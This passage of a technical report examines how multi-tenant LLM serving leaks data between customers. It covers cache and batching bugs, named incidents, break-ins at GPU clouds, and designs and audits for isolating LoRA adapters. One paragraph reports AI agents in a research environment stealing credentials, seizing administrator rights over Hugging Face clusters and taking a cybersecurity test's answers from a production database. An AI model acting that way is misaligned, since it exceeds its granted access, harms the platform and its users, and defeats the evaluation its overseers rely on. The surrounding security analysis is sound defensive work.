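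Finding faults of that kind takes a long run under realistic traffic. If an error affected one request in 100,000, a test with 600 requests, the size of Song and colleagues' run with four live servers, would miss it more than 99% of the time. Kliukovkin cites a November 2026 preprint which found that vLLM's LoRA calculations can give slightly different numbers from one run to the next. A tester who compares only the wording of answers would therefore have to separate these harmless variations from real mix-ups.

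Realistic traffic is hard to obtain. Kliukovkin found no public record of requests to a language model that identifies the adapter each request used. The nearest equivalent comes from an image-generation service and gives only the number of adapters per request. For 33 of the 62 systems, researchers invented the request times and each adapter's popularity in at least one experiment. Others took records from unrelated cloud services and assigned adapters to them.

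Whether the shared tier serves the wrong cache on 1.5% or 83.5% of requests depends on how often tenants send the same opening text, how requests move between servers, and how often servers restart. A provider could measure these in its own logs, but outside researchers cannot. Kliukovkin mainly recommends publishing a workload with adapter identifiers, or at least a model of how adapter use varies, based on real traffic.

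## Leaks and flaws reported in running services

Incident reports cover real customers, traffic and mistakes, which laboratory tests leave out. In August and September 2026, a shared language model at Cloudflare put text from some customers' requests into its answers to other customers. In other cases, intruders or security researchers reached prompts, datasets or fine-tuned models by breaking into the systems around the model. None of the cases below shows a tenant recovering another tenant's fine-tuning data from an adapter.

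### The Cloudflare leak

Cloudflare's Workers AI hosts open models for many customers on shared GPUs. On 27 August 2026 the company launched GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. By 9 September, 155 of the model's answers had included text from other customers' recent requests. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026), published on 26 October, traces the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, the serving engine.

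Cloudflare splits the work on each request between two pools of GPUs, as Corneließen explains in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026). One pool handles the prefill phase, and the other receives the resulting KV cache over a fast network link and generates the answer. To save time, the software doesn't clear the cache's memory pages after each request, so the old contents stay there until a later request overwrites them. This is common in serving engines, and it is safe as long as every request fills each page before reading it.

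Cloudflare had set a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache on the prefill GPUs could hold only 681,280 (about 65%). The company knew this before launch and assumed that SGLang would reject any prompt that didn't fit. SGLang did mark such prompts as rejected, and internally replaced each with a one-token placeholder. According to Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), which quotes from the company's report, a later check tested only whether the request had finished, not whether SGLang had rejected it, so the request continued.

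The prefill GPUs then wrote a single page of cache for the placeholder, while the decoding GPUs read all the pages reserved for the full prompt. The other pages still held keys and values from earlier requests. Because the same model had produced them, it could use them as if they belonged to the current prompt, and it wrote a fluent answer that drew on somebody else's text. The customer received an ordinary success code. All 155 affected answers were to prompts of more than 681,280 tokens, roughly half a million English words, but the leaked text could also have come from shorter prompts.

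Cloudflare's pre-launch tests checked status codes and output streaming, but not whether the answers were correct. A leaking request passed both checks. Even a test of the answers would have missed the fault unless it included an extremely long prompt.

Another SGLang user had reported the bug on 6 July, seven weeks before the launch, but described it as a fault that produced nonsense rather than as a data leak. Fragments of a stranger's document can easily look like nonsense to someone who doesn't know their source.

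Gadi Evron, a researcher at the security company Knostic, reported the leak to Cloudflare on 8 September. The next day Cloudflare reproduced the leak within 25 minutes, withdrew the model from public use, and restored it that evening with a corrected configuration and a patched engine. The prefill cache now holds about 2.04 million tokens, nearly twice the context window, and Cloudflare compares the two sizes before it deploys a model. The patched engine rejects overlong prompts before any data moves between machines. Cloudflare found no evidence of deliberate exploitation, and the affected requests looked like normal use of long prompts.

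The public notice that day mentioned only errors when using GLM 5.3, according to the copy in IsDown's *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026). Cloudflare published the full explanation 47 days later, on the same day as a post by SGLang's developers. Some delay was reasonable because other operators were running the same faulty software and SGLang's recommended fix came out only on 19 October. But Corneließen and Digital Matters both point out that Cloudflare did not state in its report whether it had told the affected customers.

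Cloudflare knew that sharing a cache carried risks. Its early August post, *Smaller, faster, safer*, describes how it fitted more requests onto the same hardware and lists protecting the cache those requests share as one of its techniques. The September flaw was in the handling of a prompt that should never have reached the decoding GPUs.

### Late writes and cancelled requests

SGLang's developers also described a wider class of faults, which they call "distributed use-after-free". If a customer cancels a request while the prefill server is still sending its KV cache, the decoding server may already have given the memory to another customer, and the late data then lands in that customer's cache. According to Corneließen, standard configurations have had this problem since the 0.4 series of early 2025. It affects installations that separate prefill from decoding and use one of three transfer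 systems. Release 0.5.21 protects two of those systems by default, and release 0.5.22 covers the third.

Release 0.5.20 therefore still had the problem, although Song and colleagues had found that it kept different salts and adapters apart in the shared cache tier. The two findings are compatible because a cache key determines which stored entry a request may use but can't prevent the memory behind that entry from holding the wrong data. SGLang can verify each transferred cache with a checksum, but this option is off by default because it adds work, and it doesn't yet support every model design.

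Nothing in the accounts of the Cloudflare leak suggests that the customers were using adapters, and separate adapters would probably not have prevented the leak. Song and colleagues showed in experiments that a model running one adapter can continue quite smoothly from a KV cache computed under another, so leftover cache pages would still have been readable.

Cancelled requests also caused a much earlier leak at OpenAI. According to cside, a web security company, a server change on 20 March 2023 led to a spike in cancelled requests to Redis, a system for storing short-lived data. The spike triggered a bug in the library that connected ChatGPT's servers to Redis, and some users saw the titles of other people's chats. The language model played no part in the leak. In a multi-tenant service, any component that reuses connections or memory can mix up customers' data, so a test that covers only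 the model and its caches will miss leaks from other components.

### Disclosed flaws and known leaks

The Cloudflare and ChatGPT cases are known leaks, because data reached the wrong people. A disclosed flaw shows only that software could leak under certain conditions, not that it ever did in a real service.

CVE-2026-73558, a flaw in vLLM that became public in August 2026, belongs to the second group. NVD's *CVE-2026-73558 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes an integer overflow that could give one user part or all of another user's result from the same batch. The faulty code runs in the feed-forward part of the model, where the server keeps a long table with a row of numbers for each token in the batch and a GPU routine combines the two halves of each row.

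To find the start of a row, the routine multiplies the row's number by its length. In a large enough batch, the product exceeds the largest whole number that the variable can hold and wraps round to a small one. The routine then reads from the wrong part of the table, where the numbers may belong to another user. If they do, the model answers the other user's request or produces a mixture of the two answers.

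Cache keys and salts do not prevent this mix-up, because it happens in the running batch. Separate adapters do not prevent it either, because unmerged serving is designed to batch requests for different adapters together. If tenant B received a result meant for tenant A, that result would contain whatever A's adapter had contributed, including any training text the adapter was reproducing.

vLLM's developers fixed the flaw in release 0.27.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) gives it a medium severity score of 5.3 out of 10, which combines a high impact on confidentiality with a high difficulty of attack. MITRE's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) lists its exploitation status as "poc", short for proof of concept. Somebody had therefore shown that the flaw could work, but the record did not classify it as under active attack. That classification would not capture accidental leaks, which need no attacker.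 A user who received a stranger's answer might simply blame the model.

Another vLLM flaw, published in June 2026, resembles the Cloudflare case more closely. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-53923* (2026) describes a flaw in the code that unpacks models stored in GGUF, a compressed file format. The software reserved memory for a whole table of numbers but filled only part of it, because a size value had been truncated. The rest still held whatever had been in GPU memory before, which on a shared server could include other users' data. This too is a disclosed flaw, and the entry attributes no leak to it.

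### Break-ins at AI cloud providers

Serving software that works correctly can still fail to protect a tenant if an outsider can get into the machine that runs it. Between April and July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis tested extensively for such weaknesses in 32 clusters from 25 providers that rent out GPUs for AI work (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*). The providers had supplied the clusters for a ranking, and the researchers examined them from a customer's position.

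They invented no new attacks. They looked for outdated software and configuration mistakes, including publicly known flaws that were more than three years old. With these they were able to:

- see information about other tenants, through open management networks, poorly separated networks, misconfigured storage and monitoring dashboards with excessive access;
- break out of containers and virtual machines, the usual barriers between customers on one server, and take full control of the machine;
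- read other tenants' data, including data on inference endpoints that served the public;
- in one case, run code inside another tenant's environment, which they demonstrated between two accounts of their own.

The exposed customer information came from banks, telecoms companies, universities, AI laboratories and a national intelligence agency. Some of the storage servers did not properly enforce permissions. An adapter file stored on one of these servers would have been as exposed as any other file, even if the serving engine carefully checked who was allowed to query the adapter.

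Nanos and colleagues limited their article to types of flaw that were already public, and they did not name the provider in the intelligence-agency case. They also did not say how many providers had each failure, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. Every affected provider either confirmed a fix in writing or had one that the researchers verified. These were demonstrations by researchers, but they involved real customers' information, and it is unknown whether anyone else had found the same flaws first.

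NEAR AI, a company that sells private access to AI models, says in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of its inference servers. From there the intruder downloaded the account details of about 100 users, and retrieved chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system. The intruder could also have watched users' requests on 8 November as the server processed them, including requests in the service's confidential mode, but this leak is unconfirmed.

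Researchers at the security company Dragos looked for leaks of this kind by putting canaries in live prompts, whereas *The Secret Sharer* and later audits planted them in training data. Over several months, the Dragos researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. If anyone tried a key, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read.

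At least three providers showed signs of leaking. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many such providers, announced on 22 November that it had removed three of them. It also withdrew the label "Zero Data Retention" from 125 endpoints, which must pass a check to regain it. As of 1 December it had not named the three providers. It said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

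The use of a key is strong evidence that somebody read the prompt containing it, because the key existed nowhere else. It doesn't show whether that person was an intruder, an employee or another customer, or whether the prompt came from a log, a cache or a running server. The method also can't detect anyone who reads a prompt without trying the key or the address.

### Exposed models and adapters

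Researchers have also gained access to fine-tuned models themselves. In April 2024 the security company Wiz showed that a customer of Hugging Face, a platform for hosting models and datasets, could access private models and datasets across the whole customer base. tianpan.co's *Cross-Tenant Data Leakage in Shared LLM Infrastructure* (2026) describes the attack as combining two weaknesses. Some model files used the pickle format, which can contain code that runs when a server loads the file, and the platform had misconfigured Kubernetes, the software that manages its containers. Hugging Face worked with Wiz to fix the weaknesses.

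In November 2024, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported flaws in Google's Vertex AI through which a deployed malicious model could copy the other fine-tuned models in its project, including adapters. An employee might deploy such a model by accident after downloading it from a public repository. Google has fixed the flaws. The copying took place within one project, so the case is most relevant to departments that share a project and count as separate tenants.

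Both attacks used an uploaded model to gain access. This danger is why vLLM's developers warn against loading adapters into a running server outside a trusted environment. A platform that accepts customers' models has to treat those models as untrusted software.

Hugging Face also suffered a real intrusion in July 2026. Nanos and colleagues report that AI agents in an OpenAI research environment used malicious dataset descriptions to obtain credentials and source code from one of the platform's machines. The agents then gained administrator rights over several clusters and took the answers to a cybersecurity test from a production database. Such rights would often give access to private models too, but the agents' target was the test answers.

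### Fine-tuning data recovered through an adapter

The table sorts the cases by route, where "access" includes break-ins that reach a tenant's prompts or files as well as its adapter.

| Case | Kind of evidence | Route | What leaked or could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Known leak | Mixed state, outside the model | Chat titles |
| Hugging Face, 2024 | Researchers' demonstration | Access | Private models and datasets |
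| Vertex AI, 2024 | Researchers' demonstration | Access, within one project | Fine-tuned models and adapters |
| CVE-2026-53923, vLLM | Disclosed flaw | Mixed state | Leftover data in GPU memory |
| CVE-2026-73558, vLLM | Disclosed flaw, with proof of concept | Mixed state | Other users' results |
| GPU cloud providers, 2026 | Researchers' demonstration | Access | Customer information and data on inference endpoints |
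| Hugging Face, 2026 | Known intrusion | Access | Credentials, source code and test answers |
| Cloudflare, 2026 | Known leak | Mixed state | Live prompts |
| Providers behind OpenRouter, 2026 | Signs of a leak | Probably access; cause not public | Live prompts |
| NEAR AI, 2026 | Known intrusion | Access | Account details and agents' chats; possibly live prompts |

No case in the table involves shared training or training text leaking from an adapter's weights. The 2024 Hugging Face case exposed private datasets, but an attacker could have taken them directly from storage. Such direct access may partly explain why no case involves a leak from weights, since someone who can copy the training files gets every record exactly, without having to guess how documents begin and check which completions are genuine. The Vertex AI case comes closest to such a leak, because an attacker who stole an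 adapter could run all the extraction and membership attacks on it in private.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that adapters don't leak in practice, because few people are looking. Cloudflare's launch tests did not examine the content of answers, and an outside researcher reported that leak after it had been possible for 12 days. Dragos needed about two million prompts to find signs of trouble at three providers, and its canaries were in prompts, so they could not have revealed what an adapter had memorized.

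Providers that find a leak may not publish it. Privacy laws can require them to notify a regulator or the people affected, but such a notification is different from a public technical explanation that outsiders can learn from. The providers that OpenRouter removed remained unnamed more than a week after its announcement. Without the later report, readers of Cloudflare's status notice would have thought there had been a brief outage.

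A memorized phrase is also much harder to recognize than the leaks in the table. Someone who sends Cloudflare half a million words on one subject and gets an answer about another has good reason to suspect a leak. But if a clause from tenant A's contracts turned up in a contract drafted for tenant B, it would look like competent legal writing. B can't check the clause against A's files, and A never sees B's answers.

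## Isolation by design and what providers promise

A service can guarantee non-interference by construction if it keeps each group's data in its own adapter and loads that adapter only for people entitled to the data. The guarantee holds only if the permissions are correct and the software enforces them. In most designs, the tenant must also trust the operator.

### One adapter per permission group

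*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan et al., 2024) describes the basic design. An organization sorts its documents by who may read them and trains a LoRA adapter on each group. For each query, a small model called a retriever ranks the adapters by relevance, and the system answers with the most relevant of those the user may access. In the paper's example, a cardiologist and a finance officer at a hospital both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist's answer draws on patients' payments, and the finance officer's draws on payroll and supply costs.

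To test the design, the researchers used 21 websites to represent 21 permission groups. They trained an adapter on each site's pages for 10 epochs, then gave the system the first half of a page and measured its perplexity (lower means better prediction) on the second half.

| Base model | Perplexity with access to the right adapter | Perplexity without access |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 4.2 | 16.1 |
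| Gemma 7B | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 28.2 |

A perplexity of 1.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 53% for each correct token, and a perplexity of 28.2 corresponds to about 3.5%. The low perplexities probably reflect a good deal of memorization, since the test used documents the adapters had trained on. Those documents are protected from users without access only because the system keeps those users away from the adapters.

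The retriever picked the right adapter 69% to 81% of the time. A wrong choice makes the answer worse but does not expose restricted data, because the system never selects an adapter the user is not permitted to use. The system still falls short of strict non-interference, because Fleshman and colleagues fit the retriever on sample documents from every group. One group's documents can therefore slightly affect which of several permitted adapters another user gets. *AC-LoRA*, a similar system, stores numerical summaries of the training documents beside each adapter and uses them to match queries. Those summaries need as much protection as the adapters.

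*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) gives an organization two kinds of adapter for the same data. "Revealing" adapters train on the raw records, and "defended" ones train on a version with sensitive details masked or blurred by noise. The preferred method is to train adapters independently, for isolation and easier auditing, but the paper also allows joint training because it is faster. Joint training would make it possible again for data to leak through shared training, which separate adapters are meant to prevent.

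### Choosing an adapter without a trained router

In *SEQR*, Fleshman and Van Durme (2025) drop the trained retriever. They argue that under strict security rules nobody should train a router on data from several protected groups, because someone with access to the router could extract information about those groups from it.

SEQR relies on the fact that an adapter tends to produce a larger output for text that resembles its training data. For an input x, it looks for the adapter with the largest value of

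‖BᵢAx‖

where the bars mean the length of the vector. All the adapters share one random matrix A, which stays frozen, so the server computes z = Ax only once. Before serving begins, it splits each Bᵢ into a product QᵢRᵢ. Multiplying by Qᵢ never changes a vector's length, so ‖Bᵢz‖ = ‖Rᵢz‖, and Rᵢ is tiny. With 1,000 adapters of rank 8 on a layer 4,096 numbers wide, choosing takes about 64,000 operations instead of 66 million.

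Fleshman and Van Durme prove that this shortcut always finds the adapter with the largest output. Their proof covers only the choice of adapter, not what an adapter reveals. The largest output is also not always the right criterion. In tests on ten language tasks, one adapter had the largest average output whatever the text was about. The researchers corrected for this using the mean and standard deviation of each adapter's output on its own training data. These statistics hold far less information than a trained router, but they are computed from private records.

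SEQR also needs a permission check before it runs. If a restricted adapter is among the candidates, a question about its subject is the kind of input that would lead SEQR to select it.

### Where the permission check sits

*Secure LLM inference*, by Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues, describes IBM's open-source secure-inference project, which checks access in a gateway in front of the model. The gateway confirms the user's identity, compares the user's role, department and clearance with a written policy, and picks a permitted adapter that suits the question. An engineer who asks for database code gets an answer from the engineering adapter, while a contractor who asks the same question gets general advice from the base model.

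Venkatesh and colleagues overstate the protection when they write that unauthorized users cannot reach restricted adapters "under any circumstances". Anyone who can reach the serving engine without going through the gateway avoids the check, and a shared cache that does not distinguish between adapters could still mix them up after the gateway has correctly checked a request.

The permissions themselves may be wrong. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) cites a November 2024 news report that customers had found Microsoft's Copilot assistant could let them read personnel documents and chief executives' emails. An adapter trained on a wrongly shared folder could expose its contents in the same way, and correcting the folder's permissions afterwards would not remove what the adapter had learned.

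### Measuring whether access rules hold

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof and a test. It defines a security domain as a set of records that require the same credentials. An answer is "relevant" to a user if the system produced it using only the base model and parameters trained on domains the user is allowed to see. Access control is correct if every answer is relevant to the user who receives it.

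The proof is that each domain's data trains only that domain's adapter, and the system activates only adapters for domains the user may access, so every answer meets the definition. This assumes the system always has a correct list of those domains and that nobody can tamper with it. Jayaraman and colleagues reject differential privacy for this purpose because its guarantee is probabilistic, and they think a system either achieves access control or doesn't.

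A proof about a design can't reveal a bug in the code, so the researchers also propose an audit. The auditor sends a query about a domain as a user with access to it, then sends the same query as a user without access. If the access rules are working, the two responses should differ. They compute two scores from this comparison.

The utility gap index measures how much worse the answers become when the wrong domain's adapter is active. To calculate the domain distinguishability index, the auditor activates one domain's adapter, uses membership inference to score that domain's training records against records from another domain, and averages the resulting AUC over pairs of domains.

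A high AUC is good in this test, unlike in an ordinary privacy test, because it shows that the adapter fits its own domain much better than the others. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the system treats every domain's data alike, regardless of who is asking.

The table gives results for an attack that compares the tuned Llama 3.1 8B with its base model, when each user is allowed to see one domain. The last column is for a single adapter trained on all the data, with a short instruction such as "use domain 1" before each query.

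| Dataset | Domains | AUC with separate adapters | AUC with one adapter and an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about dangerous technologies (WMDP) | 3 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA) | 3 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 10 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Reuters news (RCV1) | 4 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Medical articles (PubMedQA) | 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Separate adapters kept the domains almost perfectly distinct, but instructions barely separated them. The instructions differed by only one or two tokens, and this difference tended not to affect the model's output. *Permissioned LLMs* acknowledges that other wording might work better.

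The utility gap was less reliable. It was close to zero on the medical articles, even though the AUC was 1.00. The researchers had created the medical domains by clustering similar articles, so an adapter for the wrong cluster answered about as well as the right one. An auditor who compared only answer quality could have concluded that the access rules had failed.

Memorization raises the distinguishability score, so a good score doesn't mean that an adapter memorizes little. An adapter that had learned nothing would score 0.5 and fail the audit, although it could not leak anything. The score can also miss a partial mix-up. Suppose that under A's adapter, A's records have a loss of about 1.0 and B's have a loss of about 2.2. If a bug blended in a little of B's adapter and lowered the loss on B's records to 2.0, the attack would still separate the two groups almost perfectly. To detect that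 leak, the auditor would have to compare B's training records with fresh records of the same kind.

### The price of separation

Separate adapters can't learn from each other's data. On the short factual questions, ten adapters each trained on about a tenth of the data answered 2% of new questions word for word, compared with 17% for a single LoRA adapter trained on all of it. On the Reuters news, which had far more examples per domain, the separate adapters scored 18% and the single adapter 17%. Tenants with little data are therefore likely to lose the most from strict separation.

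It gets harder when a user may see several domains. Jayaraman and colleagues tried three methods:

- **Activate** runs all the permitted adapters and averages their outputs. It needs no extra training, but the adapters interfere with one another, and performance collapsed beyond two domains.
- **Merge** combines the adapters' weights in advance. It copes better with more than two domains but also gets worse as the number grows.
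- **Union** trains a new adapter for every combination of domains that some user may see. It worked best.

With two permitted domains on the short factual questions, the utility gap in word-for-word accuracy was 0.20 for Activate, 0.18 for Merge and 0.59 for Union. But Union trains a separate adapter for each combination of domains, and ten domains have 1,023 possible combinations. Real organizations would need far fewer, though the researchers say their approach does not scale beyond a handful of domains or handle deep, overlapping hierarchies. Union also complicates deletion, because one document may have been used to train many adapters.

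*PermDoRA* (2026) addresses the same problem by combining the adapters a user is allowed to access into one when a request arrives. It uses membership-inference measures to judge how distinguishable the results are and offers no formal privacy guarantee.

### One model for every tenant

In *Tenant Data Security for LLM Applications in a Multi-Tenancy Environment*, Namer, Miller and colleagues (2024) propose an alternative to separate adapters, which they accept can isolate tenants but consider potentially complex and costly. In their design, a single model serves all tenants. The operator signs each tenant's data with that tenant's key before training, the model cites its data in each answer, and the system checks the signatures on the citations before returning the answer. This check could catch an answer that cites another tenant's file, but it would not necessarily catch a memorized phrase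 with no citation or with a citation to the wrong file.

*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) trains models to take the user's role into account. The best versions use a classifier to decide whether to allow a request, and they were highly accurate. Models that generated the answer or refusal directly were roughly 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate and refused more legitimate requests. Even 99% accuracy would mean 10,000 wrong decisions in a million requests, and a determined user can keep rephrasing a question.

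The strongest objection to separate parameters comes from *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which argues that rigid partitioning is impractical because restricted knowledge is nearly impossible to separate cleanly from general abilities without damaging the model. It instead leaves the weights unchanged and steers the model's internal activations towards what the user may see. The objection is convincing for a model that has already trained on everything, but weaker against adapters, because the frozen base model already has general abilities before any tenant's data arrives. The results on the Reuters news support this, though those on the factual questions show that separation can still have serious drawbacks.

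In *DOMBA*, Segal, Shabtai and Elovici balance two models against each other, much as they later did in their defence against extraction. This suits knowledge common to several groups, but a user entitled to secrets specific to one group can't get them from the combined model.

These methods make a leak less likely, but they don't replace separate adapters for competing companies, because the shared weights still depend on every tenant's data.

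### Hiding an adapter from the operator

In all the designs so far, the operator can read the adapters, prompts and answers. *Symbiosis* (Gupta, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) is designed to let a tenant use someone else's base model without showing the adapter to the model's owner.

Symbiosis splits the model between the provider's machine and the tenant's. The provider's machine runs the large frozen layers, which all tenants share. The tenant's machine runs the adapter and the attention calculations and stores the KV cache. Whenever the tenant's program reaches a frozen layer, it sends the activations (the numbers passing through the model) to the provider and gets the layer's output back.

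This alone does not hide the adapter. The provider sees what goes into and out of its layers, and from these it can work out what the adapter added in between. The tenant therefore adds noise n to its activations x. The frozen layers are linear, so the tenant can remove the noise's effect exactly:

W(x + n) + b − Wn = Wx + b

Here W is the layer's weight matrix and b is a fixed offset. If W were 3, x were 5, n were 100 and b were 0, the tenant would send 105 and receive 315. Subtracting 3 × 100 leaves 15, the right answer. The noise doesn't reduce accuracy, and it slows the computation only slightly because the tenant can get Wn in advance. Most of the slowdown comes from sending activations over the network.

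The weak point is that the tenant must send n to the provider to get Wn. The provider then knows the noise values, though not which one the tenant used for which layer. Gupta and colleagues argue that even two values per layer give far too many combinations to guess, since a model has hundreds of such layers. That argument works only if the provider can't check its guesses one layer at a time, which they don't prove. They recommend changing the noise periodically or preparing several values.

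The tenant gets a firm guarantee that its adapter file and KV cache never leave its own machine, but a much weaker one that the provider can't reconstruct the adapter from the activations. The tenant must also be able to run and secure part of the model on its own machine, and many customers use a hosted service to avoid doing that.

### Running the adapter in protected hardware

Confidential computing relies on hardware instead. Some processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the company running the physical computer can't read it. Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) used it to protect the owner of an adapter and a party with confidential prompts from the cloud operator and from each other.

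Before either party releases anything, it checks the machine through a process called remote attestation:

1. The party opens an encrypted connection and sends a fresh random number.
2. The processor returns a signed statement that includes this number, measurements of the software that started the machine, and the connection's public key.
3. The party compares the measurements with the software it has approved. The public key shows that the connection really ends inside that protected machine.
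4. If everything matches, the adapter's owner sends the key that decrypts the adapter. The client sends prompts only after its own check.

The adapter is readable only inside the protected memory. Both parties completed these checks in 144 sessions over 12 restarts. An automatic update provided an unplanned and more demanding test. It changed three entries in the machine's boot menu, and the verifier refused to release the adapter's key, even though Intel's checks rated the platform as up to date.

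On all 400 dialogue tests, each of three models gave the same answers, token for token, in the protected service as in an ordinary program. The protected service added about a quarter of a second per request. Because both programs ran inside the same protected machine, this delay includes the time for checks and connections but not the time added by memory encryption.

The larger slowdown comes from running the model on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. Requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 11.1 seconds on average in one test. With the same software and the same 400 prompts, generating an answer took 15.1 seconds on the protected processor and 0.41 seconds on an Nvidia H20, a GPU with its own confidential mode. The GPU test included a check that the device was genuine, but not the full two-party release of secrets. Li and colleagues consider the processor version suitable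 for work that can wait, such as drafting minutes, but say that an interactive service with a model of this size needs a confidential GPU.

Their design also gives up most of the savings from shared serving. Each protected machine holds one base model and one adapter, and the 8-billion-parameter model used 29.3 of the machine's 32 GiB of memory. Serving many adapters from one protected machine would require separate keys and KV caches for each tenant, so the mixed-state problems could return inside it. LoRATEE, an earlier system that the paper describes, compromises by keeping private adapters in protected hardware and sending the base model's heavy calculations to an untrusted GPU.

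Attestation shows which software is running, but it does not prevent all leaks. Li and colleagues list several side channels that remain open. The host may be able to count a protected program's instructions, run it one step at a time, or observe how it uses shared caches. The number of network packets can reveal something about an answer's length. Both parties still have to trust Intel's hardware and certificates and all the software they approved.

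The hardware also doesn't stop the adapter from memorizing training records, so a client allowed to use the adapter can still try to extract them from its answers.

| Design | What it guarantees | Against whom | What the tenant must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters with a permission check | Restricted adapters do not contribute to an answer | Users without permission | The operator, login system, permission lists and serving software |
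| One model trained to follow permissions | No firm limit | Users without permission, to some degree | The model's behaviour and any filters |
| Symbiosis | The adapter file and KV cache stay with the tenant; noise obscures activations | The base model's provider | The tenant's own machine and an unproved argument about the noise |
| Intel TDX service | Only approved software receives the adapter's key and the prompts | The cloud operator, and the two parties against each other | Intel's hardware and certificates, and the approved software |

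### What fine-tuning services promise

Commercial services mostly make promises about access and permitted use. In their 2025 documentation, OpenAI, Microsoft (for Azure OpenAI) and Amazon (for Bedrock) all said that only the customer could use its fine-tuned model. They and Google also said they would not, by default or without permission, use business customers' data to train their general models. These terms change often, so a tenant needs to check its current contract.

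Providers draw the boundary between customers in different places when they describe how caches are separated. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not share prompt caches between organizations, and Microsoft said the same of Azure subscriptions. Google separated cached data by project. A company whose departments all use one OpenAI organization would therefore have no promise that their caches were separate, even if the departments were not supposed to see each other's prompts.

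A tenant with exclusive use of a model may still share hardware with others. Thinking Machines, which launched its Tinker fine-tuning service in October 2025, said it used LoRA so that many training runs could share the same pool of computers. Customers could also download their adapters, which frees them from the provider's serving software but leaves them responsible for protecting the files.

Microsoft says Copilot Tuning, which lets organizations fine-tune models on their own data, uses the solution from *FineACL*, its project on access control for models and agents. The project aims to prevent leaks "reliably" but gives no error rate.

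Amazon was the most direct about memorization. Its Bedrock documentation warned that a fine-tuned model could repeat some of its training data and advised customers to remove confidential data before training. None of the providers' statements set a measured limit on how much a model might memorize. A provider could keep all of its promises while a tenant's adapter revealed phone numbers to the tenant's own users.

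### When a model counts as anonymous in Europe

That risk matters under European law because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to the model itself if the model is anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous.

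Under the Board's test, the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, as must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators decide case by case and may look at how the developer selected and cleaned the data, whether training used methods such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attacks, including membership inference and the reconstruction of training data.

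Researchers recovered nearly every digit from an adapter trained on Names2IDs. Such an adapter would clearly not be anonymous if the people in the dataset were real. Isolation may help, because fewer people can query a private adapter than a published one. But access control alone does not make the adapter anonymous, because the assessment also has to consider its own users and anyone who might realistically obtain the file.

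If the adapter is not anonymous, its owner needs a legal basis for using it and may have to respond to requests to delete personal data. Separate adapters reduce the retraining needed to delete data. In AdapterSwap, removing a document means retraining only the adapter trained on it, which has less than 0.1% as many parameters as the base model.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, followed in July 2025 with guidance on how to carry out and document the analysis. The Board's opinion does not say what probability counts as insignificant or which attacks a developer must try, so neither a provider's promise of exclusive use nor a single failed extraction attempt can settle whether an adapter is anonymous.
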